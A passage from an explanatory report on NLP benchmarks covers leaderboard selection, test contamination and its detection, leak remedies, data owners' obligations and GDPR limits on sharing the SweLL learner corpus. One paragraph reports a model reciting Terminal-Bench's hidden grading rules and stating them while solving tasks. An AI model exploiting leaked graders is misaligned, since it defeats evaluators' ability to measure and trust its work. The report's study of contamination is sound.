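The two identical copies scored differently only by chance, as Arena says, but this supports the criticism because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from chance. The benefit is smaller than it would be with the same number of independent attempts, since versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 versions are equivalent to about 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how similar the versions are.

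Arena's best argument is that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky rating. Its policy of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private tests of several versions but marks the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also promises a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that the organizers had quietly withdrawn, compared with 47 officially listed as retired. But new votes don't address the advantage of having more data, and Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. Neither side is neutral, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

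### How test data get into training

Contamination is a different problem because it can happen without anyone looking at a score. Developers of language models use crawlers to collect enormous amounts of text from the web automatically. If someone has posted a test set, or a tutorial that quotes it, the crawlers may collect it.

Researchers can also give test data to a model's developer by testing the model on it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on what users typed. They had entered about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, including over 95 percent of the examples in at least one split for more than half of the datasets. Natural language inference, the kind of task that makes up much of GLUE, was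 among the worst affected.

Some of the prompts included the correct answers. Even without answers, a prompt shows the developer what the task is, and a search for the original text may miss it if it has been reworded. The study shows which data OpenAI could have used but not whether it used them, and the total is partly an estimate because a few papers didn't say how many examples they entered. Most of the leaks came before March 2023, when OpenAI opened API access to ChatGPT's models on terms that excluded such data from training.

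### How to detect contamination

Researchers have several methods, and all of them can miss contamination or raise false alarms:

- They can search the training text for test questions, if the developer has published it. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, does this for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and a match for the question doesn't show that the answer was next to it.
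- They can measure how predictable the model finds the test text. Familiar text is more predictable, but so is simple text.
- They can give the model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. Balloccu and colleagues point out that this finds only near-complete memorization, and that some commercial models have filters that stop them from reciting training data.
- They can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. A drop may also mean that the new questions are harder.

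*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses stricter evidence. The study gave four public base models (models trained on raw text but not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing. Some produced other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt. The study counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced it completely, along with the official answer. One model repeated a typo, "examble", from a programming problem.

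The table gives the percentage of leaked questions in three of the study's 20 benchmarks, and the average score on all 20 before and after marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
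| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The corrected score is too low, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Its score without the leak would be between 68.55 and 85.17. A low percentage of matches also doesn't prove that there was no leak, since the method counts only word-for-word copies. On WinoGrande, a pronoun test made of twin sentences, all four models had match rates of 13 to 14 percent, but these may not indicate a leak, because a model that sees one twin can guess the other.

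*Gaperon* (October 2025) reports that deliberately adding complete test sets late in training substantially changed its models' scores, but considers such intensive leakage unlikely in practice. ERNIE's results, a year later, suggest that this judgment was optimistic.

### How far do hidden labels protect?

None of the 20 benchmarks is part of GLUE or SuperGLUE, so the study doesn't show how badly those suites have leaked. Hidden labels should have helped, because a crawler that downloads the test files for MNLI or CoLA gets only the sentences, and a model can't memorize unpublished answers.

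This protection has gaps. The answers for five of GLUE's nine tasks were already public in some form before GLUE existed. Anyone can also label the open inputs by hand or with a good model and post the labels. Even training on the unlabeled text may raise a model's score. Balloccu and colleagues cite research in which models improved after training on a task's texts and instructions without the answers. The largest gap is that many researchers now report GLUE scores on the development sets, whose answers have always been public.

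Hidden grading rules can leak too. In Terminal-Bench, an AI agent does a computer task and must then pass tests it can't see. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and the hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, to list its instructions, and the model included all four ranges, which weren't in the instructions. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model might sometimes guess a rule, but it is very unlikely to guess four exact vocal ranges.

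### Four remedies compared

Organizers can encrypt the test files and post the password next to them, so that people can open the files but automatic crawlers collect only unreadable characters. Organizers can also put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on a marked file.

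Both methods take little effort and keep the test set open, but they depend on other people's cooperation. Renewing the questions or withholding the inputs protects the test set better but takes more work.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Are the inputs open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | Accidental collection by crawlers | Someone decrypts the files and reposts them, or pastes them into a chatbot | Yes |
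| Marker strings | Accidental training by developers who filter for them | Copies lose the marker, or developers ignore it | Yes |
| Regularly renewed questions | High scores from memorized old questions | New questions leak in turn, and scores from different years are hard to compare | Yes, once released |
| Withheld inputs | Collection from the web and labeling by outsiders | Whoever runs the model sees the questions | No |

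None of these measures can withdraw a test set that is already online, so they come too late for GLUE. Encryption and markers also have no effect on repeated use of a test set. New questions correct for it, because a system that had only adapted to the old ones loses its advantage. Withheld inputs slow it down only if the organizers also limit how often a team can submit.

### What ARC Prize withholds

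The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, withholds some test inputs and regularly renews its tests. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The foundation has published 25 of these games and 342 recordings of people playing them, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes. It keeps the other games hidden, and only scores on those games count as verified.

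ARC Prize's testing policy distinguishes two hidden sets. The foundation uses the private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, to decide its own competition. It tests leading commercial models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a "semi-private" set. This set isn't public, but the foundation has to send each game to the company's servers, because the model runs there. The companies sign agreements not to retain the data, and the foundation switches off web search during the test so that the model can't pass the questions on. The foundation still acknowledges that some material may leak over time, and it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

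The foundation also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, and says that a narrowing gap can indicate leakage. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier and models score higher on them. In ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, so leaked semi-private games would widen the gap. For the open-source entries it verifies, the foundation accepts a difference of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 3 on ARC-AGI-2. A small leak could easily change the difference without pushing it past 15 points, and so go unnoticed.

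The arrangement protects the questions well from web crawlers and competitors, but it relies on contracts to protect them from the companies with the strongest models. It also restricts who can get a verified score. The foundation chooses which models to verify, spends up to $10,000 on a run, and generally requires a commercial service to earn more than $10 million a month. Everyone else can test on the public games and post an unverified score.

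## What does an open benchmark ask of the people who own the data?

The ARC Prize Foundation makes its own games, so it can decide alone who sees them. Most language benchmarks use texts that somebody else wrote or collected, often for another purpose. Their makers therefore depend heavily on whoever controls those texts, such as a company, a university project or an examination board.

| Obligation | What happens if nobody meets it |
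|---|---|
| The right to redistribute the texts | Every user has to get them somewhere else |
| A license that allows research use | Organizers turn the dataset down |
| Fixed training, development and test sets | Scores from different papers are not comparable |
| Test answers withheld from every earlier release | Systems can train on the answers |
| A metric that a computer can calculate | People have to judge every submission |
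| Documentation | Outsiders can't tell what the labels mean |
| A scoring server | Nobody can use the hidden answers |
| Years of upkeep | The test stops working |

### Permission to pass the texts on

GLUE's makers lacked the right to redistribute one of their nine datasets, the paraphrase task MRPC. A comment in W4ngatang's *Script for downloading data of the GLUE benchmark* says that they can't host it "for legal reasons". GLUE could include the task only because others offered the files, and users must either download SentEval's copy or extract the data from Microsoft's original file. The comment doesn't explain the legal reasons, but the sentences come from online news, which is usually under copyright.

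In *LexGLUE*, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) explain that contracts are often under copyright or count as trade secrets, and that their owners fear leaks if others use them to train and test models. The contracts in LexGLUE therefore come from public filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the public terms of service of online platforms. A system that does well on these may do worse on a private lease or employment contract. Even court decisions, which are supposed to be public, can be hard to get because of bureaucratic inertia, outdated technology and concerns about data protection.

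### What did licensing keep out of SuperGLUE?

Wang and colleagues rejected many of the roughly 30 proposals for SuperGLUE because of licensing, complicated formats or too little room for systems to improve. Their appendix lists nine rejected tasks, none of them rejected over licensing. Two had unusual formats, three were hard to teach to the human annotators, and BERT already did very well on the other four. The appendix lists only tasks whose authors gave permission, so it doesn't show how common each reason was.

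SuperGLUE mentions medical texts only as a group. Wang and colleagues turned down many such datasets because researchers usually need credentials and the owner's explicit permission to see them. They also excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, but that was a separate choice about what to measure. Chalkidis and colleagues made the opposite choice for LexGLUE, favoring tasks that need legal expertise. A medical benchmark could likewise favor tasks that need medical expertise, but its creators would still have no right to share the records.

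Owners can also help adapt their data for a benchmark and still have it rejected. Ultra-Fine Entity Typing's creators helped Wang and colleagues turn the dataset's task into a series of yes-or-no questions for SuperGLUE. People then reached an F1 of 60.2 and BERT reached 55.0, and Wang and colleagues dropped the task because the gap was too small.

A license can allow research but forbid commercial use. The University of Cambridge's *Building Educational Applications 2019 Shared Task* (2019), or BEA-2019, was a competition in grammatical error correction (GEC), which means rewriting a text to remove its errors. Its main track used four collections of English, mostly written by learners and all licensed for non-commercial use only. Teams could download two of them immediately. For the other two, they had to fill out online forms, and they received the data at once or within a day. Twenty-one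 teams entered this track despite the forms, although nobody knows how many others the forms deterred.

### Dividing the data

Organizers often have to divide a dataset again, and they need information from its owner to do it well. Chalkidis and colleagues split most of LexGLUE by date. For the European Court of Human Rights, the training cases run from 2001 to 2016 and the test cases from 2017 to 2019. This resembles real use, where a lawyer wants help with a new case. One LexGLUE dataset, CaseHOLD, has no dates, so they couldn't split it this way. If examples are moved after researchers have published scores on a split, new scores can't be compared with old ones.

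The data also have to be large enough. Chalkidis and colleagues excluded very small datasets, such as those with fewer than 5,000 documents, because simple models learn little from them and small test sets give unreliable results. SweLL, with about 680 essays, would be far too small by that standard. But LexGLUE includes a dataset made from only 50 terms-of-service documents, apparently because each of their 9,414 sentences counts as an example.

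BEA-2019 had a low-resource track in which teams could use only 350 corrected texts instead of the four full collections, though they could add public text without corrections. Seven teams entered both tracks. The best lost 5.2 points, scoring 64.24 instead of 69.47, while the others lost between 10 and 25. So an owner who can release only a small corrected sample might still attract good systems, at least for English, which has plenty of other text and software available.

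### Keeping answers back in advance

An owner who wants to keep test answers secret must withhold them from the first release, often before anyone has thought of a benchmark. Quora had done this with its question pairs, and two people at the company gave the GLUE team access to the answers. One of the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge supplied unpublished examples for WNLI. The other two tasks with unpublished answers, CoLA and MNLI, were easier to arrange because members of the GLUE team had helped make both datasets. The team therefore got secret answers entirely from outsiders for only two of GLUE's nine tasks, which suggests that such answers are hard to obtain.

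Owners who have kept some data back can also release it in stages. The makers of MultiRC, a reading task in SuperGLUE, prepared several test sets and published them on a staggered schedule. Some data cannot be kept secret. One task in LexGLUE is to predict which human rights a state violated, and anyone can look up the answer in the court's public judgment.

### A score that a computer can calculate

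For GEC, an automatic metric requires a human-corrected version of each test text, called a reference. BEA-2019 used a program called ERRANT to compare each system's changes with those in the reference. In one of the organizers' examples, a learner writes "I often look at TV" and the reference replaces "look at" with "watch". A system that replaces "look at" with "see" has found the error but gets no credit for the correction.

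The official score combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives precision more weight:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

The winning system had a precision of 72.28 and a recall of 60.12, which gave it a score of 69.47. The runner-up was more precise, at 75.19, but its recall was only 51.91, so it scored 69.00.

Somebody therefore has to correct every test text by hand, in a format the program can read. Two of the four collections had incompatible systems for classifying errors and the other two had none, so the organizers converted all four to one standard. Even then, ERRANT's scores for whole systems agree only moderately with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.64 in the organizers' own check.

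### Documentation takes time

LexGLUE accepts only datasets described in a published article, because much legal data is undocumented and researchers measure the same task in different ways. Writing such an article takes time that data owners may not have. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 survey of 7,719 researchers about what stops them from making their data easy to find. The most common obstacle was organizing the data (46 percent), followed by licensing (37 percent), while 26 percent cited lack of time and 19 percent cited cost. In a 2023 survey, almost three quarters of respondents had never received any support with publishing data. These figures cover all kinds of research, and a learner corpus is probably harder to prepare than most datasets because it contains corrections and personal details.

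### Who pays for the scoring server?

DeepMind, where one of SuperGLUE's authors worked, paid to host the SuperGLUE platform. The GLUE paper by Wang and colleagues lists Google, Tencent and Samsung among its authors' funders but doesn't say who paid for the server. Neither paper gives an amount. A script that compares two files needs little computing power, so the larger expense is probably the maintainers' time.

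Organizers can use a shared platform such as CodaLab instead of running their own server. CodaLab provided computers for small jobs, typically scoring uploaded answers, but organizers who wanted to run participants' programs had to supply the machines. Keeping the inputs secret requires running those programs, so it costs organizers more than hiding only the answers. The French national research agency, the Île-de-France region and ChaLearn, an organization that runs machine learning competitions, helped pay for CodaLab's successor, Codabench (CodaLab).

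The Open LLM Leaderboard shows how much work running models for others can be. According to Fourrier, who worked on it at Hugging Face, it tested about 11,000 models in two years, or roughly 15 a day. In March 2025 burtenshaw, a colleague, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the announcement, burtenshaw didn't give cost as the reason, and recommended leaderboards that other people maintain.

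### A four-day test and seven years of upkeep

Teams in BEA-2019 had four days in March 2019 to submit their results. The organizers then kept the test open to others, and have had to move it twice. When CodaLab retired the server in 2022, they set up the competition again on a new one but couldn't transfer earlier submissions or user accounts. In January 2026 they moved it to Codabench because the whole CodaLab platform was closing. At first, scores didn't appear where users would expect them.

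The organizers also replaced the scoring program, because the old version of ERRANT relied on outdated software and had become hard to maintain. The University of Cambridge warns that scores may differ between the two versions, though the organizers have seen only very slight differences. The work in 2026 came nearly seven years after the competition, but most owners of a learner corpus have project funding for only a few years.

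Four well-known platforms closed or stopped taking submissions within ten months:

| Platform | What it did | What happened | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Tested open models | Retired in March 2025 | Leaderboards run by others |
| Ai2 Leaderboards | Ranked submissions to benchmarks | Archiving announced for mid-May 2025 | Past results, according to the plan |
| Papers with Code | Collected published results | Shut down in July 2025 | A public copy of the data |
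| CodaLab | Hosted competitions | Stopped processing submissions in January 2026 | Read-only pages and downloads |

The notices differed in how much help they offered. In *Leaderboards*, Ai2 promised to keep displaying old results but named no replacement. Letournel (2025) announced CodaLab's closure in April 2025, more than nine months ahead, in *Progressive migration from CodaLab to CodaBench*, and pointed organizers to instructions for moving. Organizers can transfer their files to Codabench without rebuilding the competition, but somebody still has to do it, so a benchmark stops working if its makers have left research.

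CodaLab closed after 13 years of service, though it was still heavily used. Codabench reports that the older platform gained 14,854 new users in 2025, its last full year. Codabench was handling over 1,000 submissions a day by December.

When Papers with Code closed, the field lost a record of scores but could still measure them. Coursera notes that the site's data are still public. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, a Hugging Face employee who posts as nielz_r blames the site's decline on neglect after Meta bought it, and describes using AI agents to read papers and build new leaderboards. The agents make this much cheaper, but nielz_r still checks the results.

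Even a plain download has to be maintained. The version history of TensorFlow's copy of GLUE lists fixes for dead links and a new source for the Quora data. Švábenský and colleagues checked 13 links to education datasets in a survey from 2020 and found that four no longer worked.

### Do owners get enough in return?

Owners can expect to be cited and to have other people work on their problem. The second benefit is easier to see in BEA-2019, a shared task on grammatical error correction. Until then, researchers had mostly tested their systems on 50 essays about two topics by 25 students in Singapore, and the systems had become too specialized. The new data came mainly from Write & Improve, a website that gives English learners instant feedback on their writing. By publishing 3,600 texts from the site with corrections, the owners led researchers to work on writing by a much wider range of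 learners, and better correction methods could also improve the website.

The organizers wrote in a later message, BEA 2019 Shared Task, that they were pleased the competition had "helped GEC take off". They are hardly neutral, and language models were improving at the same time. But the teams had to describe their methods in papers, and the organizers published every team's output, so the data owners at least received many documented attempts at their problem. A corpus project with no product to improve would gain less from those attempts.

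Citations are less certain. Švábenský and colleagues cite an estimate that sharing data brings a researcher 25 percent more citations. They also cite the 2023 survey, in which 60 percent of researchers felt they got too little recognition for sharing. Neither figure is about datasets inside a suite, where users can easily cite the suite and forget to cite the individual datasets.

SuperGLUE's citation rule applies only to papers listed on the leaderboard, so it doesn't cover the many researchers who now calculate their own scores on the development sets. Chalkidis and colleagues ask users of a single LexGLUE dataset to cite only its original paper, and users of several to cite the suite as well as the original papers. Their paper sets no penalty for ignoring this request.

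The people who make suites often own some of the data, so they lose less from careless citation. Members of the LexGLUE team had made the datasets for three of its seven tasks and created a fourth for the suite. They get credit whichever paper a user cites. The owner of a learner corpus who contributes to somebody else's suite depends on users to cite the original paper, and probably can't rely on them to do so.

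### A public file cannot be recalled

An owner who closes a server or stops updating a dataset still can't take back the copies that people were free to download. TensorFlow and Hugging Face both distribute GLUE, for example, and the software library PaddleNLP gets its GLUE data from its own copy. If a contributor to such a dataset withdraws consent, the owner can delete the original and ask the known hosts to delete theirs, but nobody has a list of everyone else who saved a copy. Deleting the file also doesn't remove the text from models already trained on it. If users have to sign a data use agreement, which sets out who may use the data and how, the owner at least knows whom to ask to delete it.

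GEC makes this harder because each submission is a copy of the learners' writing with some of the errors corrected. The BEA-2019 site offers the output of all participating teams for download. Removing one learner's essay from the test set would also mean removing it from more than 30 machine-corrected copies of the set.

Removing the essay would also change the test. The organizers could recalculate old scores without it only for systems whose output they still had, and they had to leave the later submissions behind when they changed servers in 2022. An owner who plans an open release therefore has to tell contributors, before they agree, that withdrawing later will not bring their texts back.

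## Why is it hard to share texts written by language learners?

Learners' essays are more personal than the movie reviews and Wikipedia sentences in GLUE. Learners write about their families, towns and earlier lives, often because a teacher asked them to. European law can protect such texts even after the names are removed, so the owners of a learner corpus can rarely just put it online.

### What SweLL holds

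The name SweLL covers two corpora, as Volodina explains in *On two SweLL learner corpora* (2024). SweLL-gold has about 680 essays, gathered between 2017 and 2020 with the help of teachers around Sweden. The older SweLL-pilot has 502 exam essays, 256 of them written by newly arrived refugees on an introductory language course.

Annotators rewrote most of the SweLL-gold essays in standard Swedish and labeled each change with one of 35 tags. Where a learner wrote "Jag och min family" ("I and my family"), for example, the annotators changed "family" to the Swedish "familj" and tagged the change as correcting a foreign word. A corrected essay has about 58 tags on average, or one for every five words and punctuation marks. Research on error correction needs these annotations. SweLL-pilot can't replace them because it has ratings of the writers' proficiency but no corrections.

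A learner corpus also records facts about the writers. For the pilot corpus, *SweLL on the rise* (2016) lists age, gender, mother tongue, education and time in Sweden, along with the date and title of the essay. Researchers can't simply drop these facts, because to find out whether Somali and Finnish speakers make different mistakes in Swedish, for example, they need to know each writer's mother tongue.

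### Recognizing a writer without a name

A learner's essay can identify its writer even if it contains no name. Suppose that 200 people took Swedish courses in one small town in the spring of 2018. Thirty of them speak Somali, 12 of those are men, and two of the men are over 50. If one of the two writes that he used to drive a bus in Mogadishu, anyone who knows him can tell that the essay is his.

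In this invented case, a reader could identify the writer only by combining the bus mentioned in the essay with the details on the background form. This would take no special skills, just some acquaintance with the writer, and a refugee may have good reasons for not wanting to be found.

Real essays contain many personal details. *The Devil's in the Details* (Szawerna, Dobnik and colleagues, 2025) used a sample from both SweLL corpora in which annotators had marked 3,348 words as personal. Fewer than a fifth of these were people's names.

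| Kind of detail | Marked words |
|---|---|
| Places | 1,186 |
| People's names | 624 |
| Family relations | 467 |
| Sensitive matters | 370 |
| Dates and ages | 273 |
| Schools, workplaces and other institutions | 160 |
| Other | 268 |

The family words matter for another reason too, since they often describe people who never agreed to take part in any research.

How much an essay reveals about its writer depends on its topic. In an earlier study, *Detecting Personal Identifiable Information in Swedish Learner Essays* (2024), Szawerna and colleagues note that an essay "about me" is much more likely to contain personal details than one about stress in the modern world. They divided 445 essays from SweLL-pilot into 651 passages, and 165 of these, about a quarter, had at least one personal word. Somebody had to read all the passages to identify the ones that had none.

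### What the owners have to reconcile

Volodina and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they felt "trapped" as researchers. Funders such as the Swedish Research Council and the European Commission want a guarantee that other researchers will be able to use the data, and some journals also ask for open data.

But the Swedish Ethical Review Authority requires the owners to keep the original essays for ten years, so that anyone who doubts the research can inspect them. To find a particular original, the owners need a key, a list that links learners' names to their numbers in the corpus. They also need it when a learner withdraws and wants an essay deleted. As long as the key exists, the essays remain under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

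The consent forms also limit how the texts can be used. Learners agreed to research on language learning and to uses in teaching. Their consent would not cover a psychologist who wants to study how refugees describe their flight, or a company that wants text for a general chatbot.

The owners therefore require people to apply for the data. According to Volodina, only people who live and work in Europe can get it, and only for purposes connected with education. Applicants from elsewhere can ask the university's lawyers, who decide case by case. In 2021 the owners expected that they would destroy the key after ten years and that the GDPR would then no longer apply.

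### The owners' rules and the GDPR

The regulation is less strict than the owners' rules in several places.

| The owners' rule | What the GDPR provides |
|---|---|
| Replace names and other identifying details | Research data need suitable safeguards, and Article 89 mentions pseudonymization as one. |
| Delete an essay if the learner asks | People can withdraw consent at any time, but Article 17 allows an exception if deletion would seriously impair the research. |
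| Admit only users based in Europe | Articles 44 to 49 set conditions for sending data out of the European Economic Area but don't forbid it. |
| Allow only research on language learning | Under Article 5, further scientific research with proper safeguards counts as compatible with the original purpose. |
| Keep the key for ten years | Article 5 allows longer storage for research but sets no period. The ten years are a Swedish requirement. |

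Data may leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) for countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, such as New Zealand and Uruguay. For other countries, the sending and receiving institutions can sign standard contract clauses and check that local law doesn't undermine them. Learners can also explicitly agree to a transfer once they know the risks.

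Users therefore don't have to be based in Europe. The owners' rule that they must be is also too generous in one respect, because Serbia, for instance, is in Europe but outside the European Economic Area, so the transfer conditions apply there too. The rule makes sense as a shortcut, since a small corpus project can hardly research the privacy law of every applicant's country. With more legal help, the owners could regularly admit laboratories in Canada. They still couldn't offer anonymous downloads this way, because someone has to sign the contract.

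The research exemption in Article 5 of the GDPR has limited use for existing collections. The law may treat a new study as compatible with the original purpose, but the owners have still told the learners what their essays would be used for, and breaking that promise could lose them the trust of schools and future participants. New projects can ask for broader consent at the start, since Recital 33 allows consent to whole areas of research when the exact questions are not yet known.

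Learners have a stronger right to have their essays deleted if consent is the university's legal ground for holding them. A university may instead rely on its public task as the legal ground and ask for consent for ethical reasons.

### Would destroying the key free the essays?

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymization as processing data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person "without the use of additional information", which the owner must keep separately and protect. The SweLL key is such information. Under Recital 26, data remain personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to a person. The test covers all means that the owner or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

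Destroying the key removes only one of these means of identifying a writer. If the original essays survive with names on them, they work almost as well as a key, because a simple text search would match them to the pseudonymized versions, which have nearly the same words. The content can also identify the writer, as it does with the bus driver. So the owners' reading in 2021 was too optimistic, at least for the more personal essays. It would be much easier to defend for an argumentative essay about stress, released without any facts about its writer.

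Volodina describes the texts in the SweLL-pilot corpus as anonymized, but the owners restrict access to it in the same way as SweLL-gold because both corpora contain private information in the essays and in the facts about learners.

The owners have since become more cautious. Volodina, Dobnik and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shared standards for pseudonymization of research data*, write that destroying the keys "potentially" takes data out of the GDPR's reach. They add that the Swedish Archives Act is another obstacle, because it forbids the unauthorized destruction of documentation, including keys. They also count the ten years from the release of the data, not from the end of the project as in the 2021 paper. For SweLL, both periods end around 2031.

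If the owners of a corpus destroyed the key that links learners to their essays, they could no longer find the essay of a learner who wanted to withdraw. The corpus would be easier to share, but partly because the learners had lost a right they had when they signed.

### What the EU's highest court decided in 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related question in EDPS v SRB, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form. Several of these people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed.

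The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in a 2025 press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, that an opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. A regulator therefore doesn't have to examine an opinion's content or effects before treating it as information about that person. This reasoning probably covers most argumentative essays. The court had already ruled in the 2017 Nowak case that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data.

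The Court also held that pseudonymized data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify the writers. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, calls this a relative approach. The board still had a duty to inform people, because that duty arose when it collected their comments and depended on whether the board itself could identify them.

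For SweLL, this means that a laboratory in Vienna that receives the essays without the key, and cannot otherwise identify the writers, might not hold personal data at all. The University of Gothenburg still does, and must inform learners of who will receive their essays. The judgment is much less helpful for an open download, because the learners' classmates, employers and former partners could then read the essays, and some of them could easily recognize a writer.

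The case was about Regulation 2018/1725, which governs the EU's own institutions but defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

Lawmakers are now arguing about the same definition. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under one of them, data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this change in October 2026. It wants to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymization. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position, and negotiations between the institutions can't start until it does. On 17 November the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*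 on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

Even the Commission's version would probably have done little for a corpus owner who holds the key. It would mainly have given recipients more certainty. Corpus owners therefore have no reason to wait until the reform is complete before making decisions.

### Finding the personal words

People marked the personal details in SweLL by hand, which is slow and expensive. If a program could do it reliably, schools could send in essays continuously and the program could pseudonymize them on arrival, which is one of Volodina's plans. Mormor Karl, the research project behind the 2025 paper on shared standards, studies how close programs are to doing this reliably.

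A pseudonymization program detects the personal words in a text, labels each by type, and replaces it with a substitute of the same type. In an example from the project, Deniz Kaya, who lives in Jämtland in Sweden and speaks Turkish, becomes Alex Bax, who lives in Andalusia in Spain and speaks Spanish.

Szawerna and colleagues tested the detection step on SweLL essays with a Swedish version of BERT. The table gives recall (the percentage of personal words that were flagged) and precision (the percentage of flagged words that were personal).

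| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SweLL-pilot (2024), ordinary training | 77.8 | 87.5 |
| SweLL-pilot (2024), training that gives personal words more weight | 90.2 | 55.6 |
| Both corpora (2025), personal or not | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Both corpora (2025), detailed types | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Swedish medical records, for comparison | 92.2 | 92.3 |

Szawerna and colleagues cite the medical result from an earlier study by Grancharova and Dalianis. Medical records are easier for such programs, probably because the records cover a narrower range of subjects and personal details.

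In the 2024 study, catching more personal words meant wrongly flagging more harmless ones. For every 100 personal words, the program with ordinary training missed about 22 and wrongly flagged about 11 harmless words. With the other kind of training, it missed about 10 but flagged roughly 70 harmless words, all of which a replacement program would have changed unnecessarily. These figures are rough, because the percentages imply that the test set had little more than a hundred personal words.

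A recall of 81.7 percent is too low for unsupervised use. If an essay has five personal words and the program's misses are independent, the probability that it finds all five is 0.817⁵, or about 36 percent. Almost two thirds of such essays would keep at least one real detail, which might matter if it is a surname but hardly matters if it is a single mention of Stockholm.

A program needs the detailed types to choose sensible substitutes, because a town and a surname need different replacements, but identifying the types is harder. When Szawerna and colleagues required the right type as well, recall fell to 56.9 percent. But the detailed types helped with learners' mistakes. When the program only had to decide whether a word was personal, a quarter of the words it got wrong in SweLL-gold were ones that annotators had corrected. With detailed types, this share was about an eighth. Szawerna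 and colleagues think that the program then relied more on a word's meaning in context than on its spelling.

Even finding every marked word wouldn't prove that the writers can't be identified. Volodina and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people trying to identify someone with public or background information succeeded for 10 to 40 percent of supposedly anonymized data. That range doesn't come from learner essays, so it is weak evidence of SweLL's actual risk. Having people try to identify the writers of the pseudonymized essays would measure that risk directly, and Volodina and colleagues want such tests to become standard.

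### What replacement does to the essays

The project's name means "Grandma Karl" and comes from the kind of mistake a program can make when it replaces personal details carelessly. "My cousin Tom is 24 years old" could become "My grandma Karl is 27 years old", which protects Tom but makes no sense. Even the more careful replacement of Deniz Kaya with Alex Bax loses information. The original writer speaks a different language from most people in the region, but Alex Bax speaks Spanish in Spain, so a researcher can no longer see that the text is about living in a foreign country.

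Replacement can also remove the errors that make a learner corpus useful. One learner wrote "Danska" ("Danish") but meant Denmark. Volodina and colleagues (2025) explain that the Finnish name for Denmark, "Tanska", influenced the mistake, although the learner knew that the Swedish word starts with a "d". If a program substitutes a correctly spelled country name, researchers can no longer see the influence of Finnish in that word.

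Large language models produce more natural substitutes than simple lists, but they tend to make the surrounding text more fluent. In a learner corpus this is a serious fault, because the model may correct the mistakes that researchers want to study. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) compared three methods on summarizing and classifying other kinds of text. Programs that recognize names did best at protecting privacy and preserving performance on these tasks, while a language model did best at keeping the text intact. The study warns that sending private text to an outside company's model can defeat the purpose of anonymizing it. The Mormor Karl project has continued to work on substitutes, and its *Project Publications* lists a 2026 paper about generating them for Swedish and English.

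How much the changes matter depends on the task. In the project's experiments on essay grading so far, replacing first names in learner essays with names from other cultural backgrounds did not change automatic grades and had no clear effect on human assessors. But these experiments changed only first names, and that probably affects a grade less than garbling a family relation would.

Error detection is more sensitive to the replacement of personal details. SweLL marks some replaced details with codes such as "A-city", and Volodina and colleagues found in 2021 that their programs predicted an error each time a sentence contained one. A benchmark with such sentences would partly test whether systems had learned to ignore the codes. The team planned to replace every city code with an ordinary place name, which is easy, but finding similar replacements for jobs or illnesses is harder.

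### Privacy or business?

Corpora of learner English have very different access terms, and the differences don't follow from privacy alone.

| Corpus | Contents | How researchers get it |
|---|---|---|
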